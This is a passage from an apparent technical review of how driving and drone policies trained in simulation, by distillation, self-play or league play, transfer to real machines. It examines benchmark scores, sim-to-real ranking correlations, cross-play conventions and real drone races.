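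The full Gigapixel student scored 38.5 in HUGSIM and 50.1 on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark in which a policy plans a few seconds of driving from images of a single moment. The same network trained by imitating human drivers scored 35.7 and 48.3. Adding synthetic examples of recovering from mistakes raised the imitation version's scores to 38.1 and 54.7, which put it above the Gigapixel student on NAVSIM-v2.

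DriveZero distils its teacher differently and relies more on real logs. Its benchmark teacher learned in scenes that started from nuPlan recordings, with goals taken from where the recorded car went next. The surrounding vehicles followed either their recorded paths or a simple car-following rule. The researchers used self-play for the road fleet but not for the main benchmark results, because they found it helped little on nuPlan. They suggest that nuPlan cannot reward better interaction because its own traffic follows the same simple rule. This explanation is plausible, but the benefit of self-play remains unproven.

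DriveZero's student never drives during training. For each recorded frame, the teacher receives the object list and drives on from there while other road users move as recorded, and the student learns to predict the teacher's path from the real camera images. *DriveZero* reports that no human trajectory served as a target. On the older NAVSIM-v1, copying the teacher scored 93.6, slightly below the 93.9 for copying human drivers. Copying the teacher scored higher, at 94.4, only when training also included its paths to other destinations, which recordings cannot supply. With 237,000 additional synthetic scenes, *DriveZero* reports 46.6 in HUGSIM and 57.1 on NAVSIM-v2.

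| | Rowe and colleagues | *DriveZero* | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's starting scenes | Real logs | Real logs | Generated on real road maps |
| Other vehicles in teacher's training | Same policy | Recordings and a simple rule | Same policy |
| Use of real camera images | Adapting the student's image processing | All of the student's driving lessons | Fitting an image network to the teacher |
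| HUGSIM, 345 scenes | 38.5 | 46.6 | 51.8 |
| NAVSIM-v2 | 50.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 |

The scores in the last column should be read with caution, because Xiong and colleagues' image network had also trained on 300,000 images rendered from HUGSIM's test scenes. Training on these images raised its score from 57.4 to 63.6 on the group of scenes mentioned earlier. Their HUGSIM entry also used a stand-in plan that automatically meets the comfort criteria.

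All three systems share a weakness because the teacher receives information that no camera can provide. Suppose that a parked van hides a cyclist in one scene out of ten. The teacher's list includes the cyclist, so the teacher brakes in that scene and drives on in the other nine. The student gets nearly the same image all ten times, so its closest imitation of the teacher is to brake with 10% probability. A careful driver would slow down every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it always knows whether a cyclist is there.

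In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) remove the mismatch by training a policy without object lists. The policy learned over 5 million simulated hours, mostly by self-play, from flat-coloured drawings of what each car's cameras would show, so it couldn't see a cyclist who was hidden from the cameras. They then trained an image network to produce the same internal signals from a camera image as from the matching drawing. This needed little data, because the network had already learned from over a billion images to represent cars and roads consistently in different light and weather. After training on 2.2 hours of camera views, the system beat the best competing camera planner, which had trained on 1,800 hours of driving, on one set of scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator. A policy that had learned from object lists transferred less well with the same method.

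### Simulating what the sensor would record

Simulated sensors differ mainly in how they trade speed for realism. Box worlds and flat drawings are fast enough for self-play, but they leave out anything not in the object list. Rowe and colleagues give debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting as examples, and Xiong and colleagues add brake lights and hand signals. A policy trained in such a world cannot learn that a cyclist's raised arm means a turn.

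Neural reconstruction starts from recordings of a real place. In its most common form, Gaussian splatting, a program fits many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs to the recorded images and can then draw the scene from a slightly different position. HUGSIM works this way. The pictures look realistic near the recording vehicle's path but usually get worse further away, where no camera recorded the scene.

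A generative world model is a video network that has learned from many recordings to predict the next images from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. It isn't tied to a single recorded street, but it can also produce events that would not happen in reality. AlpaSim can use either method, because it runs the camera renderer, the physics and the driving policy as separate programs. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes replacing AlpaSim's usual renderer with a generative model. Both methods are still slow compared with object lists, so developers use them mostly for adapting and testing a policy that has already learned to drive. (Synthetic crop images do a similar job in training farm machines.)

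### What a score on these images covers

NAVSIM tests perception and a single planning decision. The policy receives recorded images of one moment and returns a plan for the next four seconds, which a program scores for collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road. NAVSIM-v2 adds a second stage with synthetic images from positions slightly off the recorded path, to test whether the policy would recover. But the policy never continues from where its own plan leads, so the test may miss a small error repeated at every step.

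HUGSIM and AlpaSim are closed-loop, so such errors do accumulate. But the images are still reconstructions, mostly of ordinary streets in ordinary weather, and the steering, brakes and delays are simulated too. A higher score can also mean worse driving in HUGSIM's "extreme" scenes, in some of which other road users hit the policy's car whatever it does. According to Xiong and colleagues, a policy that accelerates straight ahead scores 22.7 on these scenes, while their own system, which waits for oncoming vehicles, scores 16.2. Rowe and colleagues likewise found that their imitation-trained comparison policy did better than Gigapixel on the extreme scenes, apparently by driving fast enough to get away from the attackers. Over the whole test set, its collisions happened at 5.3 m/s on average, against 2.0 m/s for Gigapixel.

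All of these results count as simulation on this report's four-grade scale, including the tests behind the phrase "real-camera driving" in the full title of *ARGUS*. The camera-based students in Gigapixel, DriveZero and TerraTransfer++ got their scores without driving a real car. Xiaomi's road fleet used the teacher with a perception module, not the student that scored 46.6, so the field trial does not validate that score.

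### Whether simulated rankings hold on real machines

A simulated test can still be useful if it ranks policies in the same order as their real-world performance, but this isn't guaranteed. In the Duckietown experiment described earlier, the policy that did best in simulation did worst on the real robots.

Researchers use three main measures to check the order. Pearson's correlation, r, shows how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the ranks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that ρ penalises every swap of neighbours equally, even if the two policies are almost equally good. The mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses, accounts for the size of the difference. For each policy, it finds the largest gap in real-world performance between that policy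 and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 88% and 40% of the time on real robots. The average violation is 1.3 percentage points if the simulator swaps the first two and 32 if it swaps the last two, although ρ is 0.5 in both cases.

Many published correlations compare one simulated test with another. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) ranked eight driving systems by their NAVSIM-v1 scores and by their scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, and found a correlation of ρ = 0.90. The system in third place on NAVSIM came fifth in Bench2Drive. A simpler measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving (ρ = −0.36). *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced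 the method behind NAVSIM-v2, also reports a strong correlation, but again with simulated driving. These results support replacing a simulated test with one that needs less computation, but they do not show that either test predicts performance on a road.

Comparisons with real machines are rarer. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors on recorded data predict closed-loop driving poorly. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA, and the study also tested the measure on a small-scale real vehicle. Two other studies re-ran real drives in simulation. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) ran the same onboard software on real roads and in reconstructions of them, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real one in 50 clips. *Sim2Val* (2025) replayed two seconds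 of each on-road event and simulated the next eight. It reports a high correlation between real and simulated measures such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. But these studies compare individual drives, and a simulator that reproduces one policy's drives well may still rank several policies wrongly.

The most direct evidence on rankings comes from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving policy in a generative world model and in real vehicles. It reports the same order in both, with r = −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and r = −0.84 for braking too late. The signs are negative presumably because one scale counts failures and the other good results. With only six versions, a correlation of that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.99 in magnitude. All six also came from one developer, so the result may not carry over to policies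 trained differently, such as by self-play. Even a perfect correlation would not make the simulated failure rate correct, because a simulator that showed exactly half of every policy's real rate of hazardous lane changes would still give a correlation of 1.

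## Other drivers, robots and people who behave differently from those in training

A robot trained with accurate physics and given clean sensor data can still crash when an oncoming machine or person does something its training partners never did. Any simulator with unrealistic traffic has this problem. Multi-agent training adds another source of it, because the partners are learning too. The policy and its partners adapt to each other's habits and can end up driving in a way that works only within their group.

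### Conventions and cross-play

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor just wide enough for both. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. Neither the physics nor the reward favours a side, so each training run settles on one by chance, and robots from the same run then always pass each other. When robots from two separate runs are paired, half of the pairs keep to the same side and always pass, while the other half always collide, so average success falls from 100% to 50%. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives almost the same example.

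Real tasks contain many such choices, such as who goes first at a doorway or what a flashing light means. If agents from two separate runs must match on all k independent two-way conventions to succeed together, their probability of success is 2^−k, or 12.5% for three conventions and about 3% for five.

Cross-play measures this by pairing policies from separate runs. If π and π′ are two trained pairs, each with a policy for robot 1 and a policy for robot 2, their cross-play score is

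XP(π, π′) = ½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ].

The gap between programs' average score with their training partners (self-play) and with programs from other training runs (cross-play) shows how far they depend on private conventions, and it can be very large. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A strong self-play method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play pairing, a program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated it as "play your second card".

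These problems may never arise in a warehouse where every robot runs the same policy. They start when a second supplier's robots arrive, when half the fleet has received an update from a new training run, or when a person walks in.

### Behavioural errors in the simulation bound

The simulation lemma described earlier limits the loss from an error ε in the simulator's transitions. Other agents' behaviour enters the same formula. Suppose that n other agents choose their actions independently in any given situation, and that each one's simulated action probabilities differ from the real ones by at most δ in total variation. The errors then add up:

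ε_total ≤ ε + nδ.

In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99, a maximum return of 100 and ε = 0.001, the standard bound allowed a loss of 9.9. Adding ten other agents with δ = 0.001 each raises ε_total to 0.011 and the bound to 108.9. This exceeds the maximum return, so the bound is uninformative. Lobel and Parr's corrected version gives 52, about half the maximum, even though each simulated agent is almost exactly right.

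Real values of δ are probably much larger than 0.001. In the corridor, a partner with the opposite convention has δ = 1 at the moment of meeting, because it always takes an action that the simulated partner never took. The corrected bound then allows a loss of 99 out of 100. The robots do collide in this case, although bounds of this kind usually greatly overestimate the loss.

### Why the guarantee from chess does not extend to traffic

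Self-play's best-known successes, in chess, Go and poker, are in two-player zero-sum games, where theory offers some protection against unfamiliar opponents. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. Write v for the result that the first player gets there. The first player's equilibrium strategy π* then satisfies

J(π*, ρ) ≥ v for every opponent ρ.

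In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium opponent already does as much damage to π* as any opponent can, so π* scores higher against an opponent that does less well. Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs are therefore interchangeable, although actual training only approximates them.

The corridor has no such guarantee. When both agents keep left, they are in equilibrium and always succeed, but an agent that keeps left always fails against one that keeps right. Zero-sum games with three players also lack the guarantee. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. All showing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who changes alone has to pay. But if two players switch to tails, the one who stays with heads loses 2. Some drone-racing policies also fail against opponents from outside their training group, as the next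 section describes.

Road users have only partly shared interests, so a policy that scores well in self-play may still drive badly among people. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) achieved one of the best self-play scores in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They trained a single policy to drive all the cars in 10,000 traffic scenes, with maps, starting points and destinations taken from real recordings. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their destinations and 0.44% collided, averaged by scene. The collision rate was 1.8% when they excluded the many cars that started next to their destinations. The researchers estimated that this was roughly one crash every 30 minutes, far worse than human drivers. The scenes lasted nine seconds and left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. The main limitation is that the same policy drove all the cars,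 so the results do not show how it would handle other drivers.

### Other-play and varied partners

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, trains a policy to avoid conventions that a stranger couldn't guess. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one that stands out. Other-play finds it by changing the training objective to

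maximize over π: E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping left and right in the corridor. A robot that keeps left then collides with its relabelled partner half the time. If both robots can instead slow down and edge past each other for a reward of 0.9, other-play will prefer that to an average of 0.5.

In Hanabi, other-play shuffled the card colours. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24. An extra training task, predicting which of one's own cards are playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program.

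The self-play program in that test had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed only in their random seed. Its score fell by more than half when its partners were people. Good cross-play may be necessary for working with people, as Hu and colleagues argue, but it is a poor predictor of how well a program will do with them.

Other-play can also leave several equally good but incompatible solutions. Treutlein and colleagues prove that a shared tie-breaking rule solves this, but point out that the method should make it unnecessary to agree on an arbitrary rule in advance. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooperative cooking game, other-play improved cross-play scores in most kitchens, but they remained far below self-play scores. Self-play agents used private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with a new partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong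 dish.

Researchers usually test cooperation by pairing runs of one program that differ only in their random seed, which could miss problems between separately written programs. To check this, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play for another cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 whose own runs played well together. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 and pairs from different versions 4.85, so the usual test seems adequate in this case. But all 11 versions used the same method, and robots from different manufacturers might not.

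A more basic drawback of other-play for road traffic is that it treats left and right as interchangeable. Drivers in any one country already keep to one side, and a policy should use that information. The method looks better suited to robots from different suppliers in a new warehouse.

Another remedy is to train one policy with many different partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes a typical set of 16 partners. Training rewards them for playing differently from one another, and partly trained copies serve as the weaker players. Gigaflow, the driving simulator mentioned earlier, produces different driving styles by randomizing the cars' rewards.

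The usual test of this remedy is rather easy, because the new partners come from the same procedure as the training partners. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), two standard population methods got worse when that procedure changed, but a policy trained with partners that had human-like limits on perception and movement did not. That policy has not yet been tested with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and Liang (2026) vary the surroundings as well as the partners and report better results than the methods they compared theirs with. This is closer to what a delivery robot needs, since it will meet new people in new buildings.

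A few recent studies tested agents with real people, again in games. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 online participants each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. An agent that adapted to its partner's apparent strategy achieved higher team scores than one trained as a best response to a population of partners, and participants trusted it more. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, so faster reactions cannot explain the difference. A follow-up, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), also replaced a simulated partner halfway through an episode, as might happen when workers change shifts.

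The closest evidence on people and robots sharing an aisle comes from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which counted how often 40 participants and their software partners got in each other's way in a kitchen game. Its method reduced these collisions, but agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The researchers attributed this to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

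### Self-play with a little human driving

The most direct way to teach a policy the conventions of human traffic is to use recordings of it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a network, τ, to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from it:

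maximize over π: E[ Σ γᵗrₜ − λ D_KL(τ ‖ π) ], with D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) log( τ(a) / π(a) ).

The first sum runs over time steps and the second over the available actions. The penalty D_KL is zero if the policy gives every action the same probability as the imitated driver. It becomes large if the policy gives a very low probability to an action the driver often takes. The weight λ was small, 0.06 in the main comparison, so the policy could depart from the imitation network when the network's predictions were bad. This was necessary because the network on its own collided about 14% of the time.

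Each policy then drove in 10,000 unseen scenes, once with copies of itself controlling the other cars and once with the other cars replaying recorded human driving.

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recordings | Goals reached among recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Alone among recordings, with human penalty | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

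The policy trained by plain self-play collided three times as often when its partners changed, and adding the penalty nearly halved its collisions with recordings. The last row is less favourable to multi-agent training, because the policy trained among recordings had fewer collisions with them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky emphasize that self-play reached more goals than training among recordings, even when the test used recordings.

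Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion steps of self-play, over a hundred times more than the earlier work. They also counted collisions that the policy caused separately from those in which a recorded car drove into it. With 30 minutes of human data, the rate of at-fault collisions with recorded traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. The rate was 1.6% for an imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving, about 2,500 times as much human data.

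The remaining collisions were also milder. Speed changed by more than 15 mph at impact in about 50 of the plain policy's collisions, but in only about one of the regularized policy's. But departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, which offsets part of the gain. The regularized policy also took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, versus 3.8 for the plain one, so some of the improvement may come from driving more slowly, which is sensible but isn't evidence of better coordination.

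The 2026 study again included policies trained alone among recordings, which had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2–0.3% with recordings and 0.8–1.2% with copies of themselves. In both studies, the policies trained among recordings collided least with recordings, and those trained by regularized self-play collided least with copies of themselves. Neither kind of partner is a real driver, so these tests can't show which training method would be safer on a road.

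### Hard but solvable scenarios

Partners in ordinary self-play tend to become cooperative, so a policy gets less and less practice with bad driving. Asymmetric self-play supplies that practice on purpose. Earlier researchers had used it to make one agent set goals that another could not yet reach. At the self-driving company Waabi, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, adapted it to driving. A teacher policy controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars collide. It then has to show that a collision was avoidable, by controlling the student's cars as well and getting everyone through safely. In outline, the two scores are

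teacher = student's collisions − teacher's own collisions + β × realism,
student = −student's collisions + β × realism,

where β sets the weight on staying close to recorded driving. Because the teacher could go easy on itself in the second run, the system replays the attacking cars' actions from one run in the other. As the student improves, the teacher has to find new weaknesses.

In one study, policies trained on ordinary highway recordings were tested on more than 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking. The policy trained by asymmetric self-play collided in 8.2% of them, compared with 13.7% for ordinary self-play and 40.4% for plain imitation. But the ordinary self-play policy also had a hand-written reward and no human data, so the teacher in asymmetric self-play is not the only reason it did better.

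Tests that removed one part of the teacher's score are more informative. Without the realism term, the student's collision rate in emergencies rose to 18.6%, compared with 8.8% for the full method in the same set of tests. When the teacher no longer had to show that its scenarios were solvable, the emergency rate fell to 2.1%, but the rate in ordinary highway traffic rose from zero to 1.75% because the student had learned to make unnecessary, extreme evasive manoeuvres. A developer who looked only at the emergency tests would have chosen this last variant.

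The teacher's scenarios also helped driving systems that the teacher had not trained with. A planner that used simulated laser-scanner data collided in 58% of the emergencies after training on ordinary highway scenes, and in none after training on the teacher's scenarios. All of this took place in simulation, where scripted cars caused the emergencies.

### Recordings and scripted models in place of people

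Recorded drivers cannot react, so a replay test counts some crashes that a real driver would have prevented by braking. It can also miss crashes. If the policy's car hesitates at a junction, a real driver might start to move, stop again and end up in its path, but the recorded driver carries on as before and the test counts a safe pass. Counting only at-fault collisions removes some of the false crashes but does not detect the missed ones. In the 200 most difficult scenes, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' regularized policies had at-fault collision rates of 2.1–2.8%, and some of those collisions were probably unavoidable because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

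Scripted drivers react only in the ways that someone has programmed. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the third kind of traffic in the same study, follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to keep a safe gap to the car in front. They can be used to test whether a policy brakes too suddenly for the car behind, but not whether it responds appropriately to a driver who edges forward to claim a gap.

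Learned models of human drivers could be better stand-ins than either. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, trained self-play agents to stay close to a large model of human driving. The agents scored 0.741 on Waymo's benchmark for realistic traffic, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. For pedestrians and cyclists, they scored 0.729 compared with 0.648. But the benchmark measures similarity to recorded behaviour, so a car that safely drives straight on loses points if the recorded driver turned into a car park.

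Chang and colleagues also used their agents as traffic for testing 38 driving planners. The planners' scores matched their scores in recorded traffic less closely than when an imitation model supplied the traffic. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their agents react more realistically. They may be right, but unrealistic reactions would lower the agreement too, and only the planners' results among real drivers could show which explanation is correct.

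People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. If a delivery robot always stops for pedestrians, the regulars in a building may learn to walk straight in front of it, and recordings made before the robot arrived cannot include this behaviour. Because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy, δ has to be measured again after deployment. None of these driving studies tested a policy with live human drivers, even in a driving simulator. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that one way to begin is to have the policy drive alongside people in virtual reality.

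## Whether competition in simulation makes real machines robust

Drone racing provides the strongest physical evidence on whether training against opponents makes a machine more dependable. Two research groups trained racing drones against one another in simulation, then flew them in an indoor arena, in one case against a human champion. Both groups conclude that competition helped. Pasumarti and colleagues report that their competitive policy transferred to real drones more reliably than one trained alone. Geles and colleagues call multi-agent training "essential safety scaffolding" for machines that share space. However, the experiments measured only some of the things "robust" can mean.

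### Three meanings of robustness

As before, J(π, ρ) is the performance of policy π among others whose behaviour is ρ. Average robustness is performance over the kinds of opponents and conditions that training covered:

A(π) = E[ J(π, ρ) ], with ρ drawn from the training opponents.

It includes ordinary variation in weight, batteries and air. Robustness to new opponents is also an average, but ρ comes from somewhere else, such as another training method, another manufacturer or the public. Worst-case robustness is performance against the most harmful opponent possible:

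W(π) = min over ρ of J(π, ρ).

A robot's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. Suppose a delivery robot gets safely past 999 of every 1,000 people it meets, and the other makes a movement that sends it into a wall. Its success rate is 99.9% on average and zero in the worst case, when someone makes that movement. The fault matters little if people make the movement only by chance, but anyone who discovers it can stop the robot every time.

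Researchers can estimate both averages by sampling opponents, but they cannot establish W this way because the sample may not include the worst opponent. Finding a harmful opponent shows only that W is no higher than the policy's score against that opponent.

### A reward for winning, and someone to beat

Pasumarti and colleagues used drones weighing 32 grams and two tracks, each with and without obstacles. Most earlier racing policies learned from a progress reward, paid at every step:

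r = previous distance to the next gate − current distance to the next gate.

This reward is negative whenever the drone moves away from the gate, so a detour around an obstacle lowers the drone's total reward before it can raise it. The sparse reward described earlier instead depends only on gates and laps and favours the drone in front, apart from small penalties for crashing and rapid rotation. Training with each reward, both alone and against one opponent, produces the four policies.

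| | Trained alone | Trained against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress reward | Completed 98–100% of simulated runs without obstacles and none with them; real speed gap 0.76 m/s | Also failed with obstacles in simulation; transferred badly, speed gap not reported |
| Sparse reward | Completed 94–100% without obstacles; with them, 98% on the simpler track and none on the harder one; speed gap not reported | Won 91% of simulated races on average; real speed gap 0.43 m/s |

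The two policies in the bottom row differ only in whether they trained with an opponent, so comparing them in simulation is a fair test of the effect of competition. On the simpler track without obstacles, the policy trained with an opponent won 62% of its 50 races against the one trained alone. The researchers find the benefit clearest on the tracks with obstacles.

One likely reason is that a drone flying alone is always in the lead. It collects the full reward for each gate however slowly it flies, and only discounting favours faster flight. On the simpler track, the solitary policy averaged 3.57 m/s in simulation with this sparse reward, compared with 4.07 m/s with the progress reward. A slow drone loses races when it has an opponent, so competition adds the pressure for speed that the sparse reward otherwise lacks.

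The comparison of transfer to real drones does not isolate the effect of competition, because one policy was trained against an opponent with a sparse reward and the other was trained alone with a progress reward. Both used the same simulator, randomization and hardware. On the simpler track, the difference between average speed in simulation and in reality was 0.43 m/s for the first policy and 0.76 m/s for the second. The first policy also crashed less often on the real track, although neither had crashed in simulation, and it was the only one to complete the real track with obstacles.

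But these two policies differ in both the reward and the presence of an opponent. An opponent may help by pushing the drone off its preferred line during training, which works like extra randomization. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest something similar but leave the analysis to later work. The sparse reward may also help by itself, because it lets the policy choose a path with more room for error. Speed gaps for the other two policies in the table would help separate these explanations.

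The best available clue is that the policy trained with the progress reward against an opponent transferred badly. Having an opponent is therefore not enough for good transfer, and the sparse reward probably contributed to the better results. The comparison is complicated, though, because that policy also received a reward for overtaking, which the researchers suspect was hard to balance with the progress reward.

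The speed gap measures average robustness, or how much ordinary flight changes when real physics replaces the simulator's. Races between separately trained policies test robustness to new opponents, but each comparison included only three real races. Even three wins out of three would be compatible with a true win rate of about 30%. On the harder track, the competitive policy won two races against the solitary policy trained with the progress reward, and the third ended in a draw after a collision.

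### How a poor opponent made a good policy crash

Pasumarti and colleagues also raced all four policies against one another on the simpler real track. The competitive policy beat the solitary progress-reward policy in their direct races, but the two had the same average win rate. This was because the competitive policy drew three races with the policy that had transferred badly, which was otherwise the weakest of the four. In two of those races, the competitive policy crashed while clearly ahead. In the third, the crash came at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate.

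The likely cause is the competitive policy's input. At every step, its network receives the opponent's position and velocity along with the drone's own state, and converts them into thrust and rotation commands. During training, the opponent was a drone learning at the same time, and the network adjusted to how such a drone moves. An opponent whose policy has transferred badly moves differently. Because the network has no separate rule for ignoring an opponent that poses no threat, unfamiliar opponent positions and velocities can disturb the drone's flight even when there is nothing to avoid.

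A hint of this had appeared in simulation. The competitive policy's win rate fell to 62% and 66% against two of the other policies on the simpler track, often because the opponent ran into it or flew erratically.

These crashes also complicate the earlier division of the sim-to-real gap into physics, sensing and other agents, because a physical error in one machine can become a behavioural error for its neighbour. The opponent used the same network in simulation and in reality, but it did not cope with the real drone's dynamics. It therefore flew differently, and the other policy faced behaviour that was unfamiliar to it. In a robot fleet, one machine with a worn wheel might similarly disturb others that work well.

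### League play and simulated downwash

Geles and colleagues raced larger drones, weighing 220 grams, at up to 22 m/s on a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. Up to four flew at once. Drones this close together disturb one another through the air as well as by collision, because each propeller drives a stream of air downwards. Its initial speed is approximately

v = √( T / (2dA) ),

where T is the propeller's thrust, d the density of air and A the area that the propeller sweeps. For one of these drones the formula gives about 7 m/s when hovering and 18 m/s at full thrust.

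The simulator represents this stream, called downwash, with particles. At each step it releases 96 particles below each rotor, lets them spread and slow down, and calculates the wind on any drone that flies through them. The researchers describe the airflow model as very coarse, but it changed what the policies learned. In one experiment, two drones flew in circles, with one drone half a metre above the other. A lower drone whose policy had trained with downwash sped up to leave the disturbed air and kept a steady height. When the policy had trained without downwash, the lower drone's height varied depending on where the upper drone was.

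Most of the evidence for league play comes from two sets of simulated races, which are easy to confuse with each other and with the real races.

| Races | Grade | Who raced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to eight drones | Simulation | Copies of one policy | Average crash rate 23.30% for league play, 77.99% for policies trained alone |
| 64,000 four-drone races | Simulation | Mixtures of policies from five training methods | League play had the highest race completion |
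| Three four-drone races | Laboratory hardware | Copies of the league-play policy | 90.87% completion |
| Four races with three drones and a human | Laboratory hardware | Copies of the league-play policy and one champion | 91.67% completion for the policy, 58.33% for the human |

Race completion is the average share of the 21 gates that a drone passes before it crashes or finishes. A drone that crashes after ten gates counts as 48% complete, so race completion is higher than the share of drones that finish.

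The crash rate fell from 77.99% to 23.30%, but the comparison puts the policies trained alone at a disadvantage. They have no information about opponents, and identical copies choose the same racing line, so four that start at equal distances from the first gate have an 85% probability of colliding there. Few operators would release a group of machines that cannot detect one another. A more useful comparison would give the policies trained alone a conventional collision-avoidance system, like the shield on the miniature cars described earlier.

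Independent learners, by contrast, do observe their opponents. Four policies that trained together almost never collided with one another, because each had settled into a different racing line. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%. The policies had learned conventions that depended on the opponents they trained with, which cross-play is meant to expose.

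League play, which trained with four drones, did better than independent learning. When four copies raced each other, the average drone covered about 90% of the distance. This share fell gradually as more drones were added. Geles and colleagues treat this as evidence of generalization to larger groups, and league play did hold up better than the alternatives, but in eight-drone races the average drone covered only 56% of the distance.

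The 64,000 mixed races come closest to a test of robustness to new opponents. The researchers took four policies from each training method, drew 1,000 combinations of opponents, and ran each from 64 sets of starting positions. Policies trained by ordinary self-play completed about 80% of their races. Those trained by league play completed more and flew faster, averaging 4.96 seconds a lap against 5.06 for self-play. Policies trained alone were fastest at 4.93 seconds and took the most first places, but failed to complete most of their races.

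The league-play policy had trained against two kinds of opponent that also appeared in the test, policies trained alone and independent learners, while the ordinary self-play policy had trained against neither. The result therefore supports training with varied opponents, but it is weaker evidence that such training prepares a policy for kinds of opponent it has not trained against.

League training gives the drones opponents to practise against, but how safely they fly also depends on the penalties the designer sets in the reward. Geles and colleagues penalize a drone for coming within 20 centimetres of another and add a penalty for collisions that grows with speed. When they weakened these penalties under the same league training, the drones' flight became faster but riskier. This complicates their suggestion that the policies learn safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints".

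Unlike Pasumarti and colleagues, they also kept a progress reward, and their policy transferred well, so the progress reward cannot fully explain the poor transfer in the other study.

### The races on real drones

The three real races among four copies of the league-play policy can be compared fairly directly with simulation. Completion was about 90% in simulation and 90.87% in reality. This is good evidence of average robustness in conditions that include real downwash. However, the evidence comes from only twelve flights, and flights in the same race are not independent because one collision can end two of them.

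The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion. He and the policy both completed every time trial. His best single lap took 5.19 seconds, and the policy's took 5.10. In five one-against-one races the policy always finished, while he averaged 53.33% completion. Against three autonomous drones he averaged 58.33% over four races. He told the researchers that falling behind early pushes pilots to take riskier lines, and in the recorded flights he crashed into gates or lost control while trying to catch up.

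The human pilot's crashes are better evidence of how people race under pressure than of how the policy handles people, because the autonomous drones were usually ahead of him and had little need to avoid him. Geles and colleagues note that a drone leading a duel faces almost no risk of colliding with its opponent. The nine races included one mid-air contact between an autonomous drone and the pilot's drone, and in one race two autonomous drones collided, which let him finish second. The races did not compare league play with other training methods, so they cannot show that it made the encounters safer.

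Both drone studies also depend on motion capture. Pasumarti and colleagues used 25 cameras around the arena, and Geles and colleagues used 42, to track the position and velocity of every drone. In the second study, a desktop computer ran all the policies and sent commands to the drones, while the human pilot flew from a video image. The researchers added noise to the simulated measurements and sometimes withheld opponents' positions during training, but they name onboard vision as the next step. Their proposed extension to warehouses would also need onboard vision or similar tracking throughout the building.

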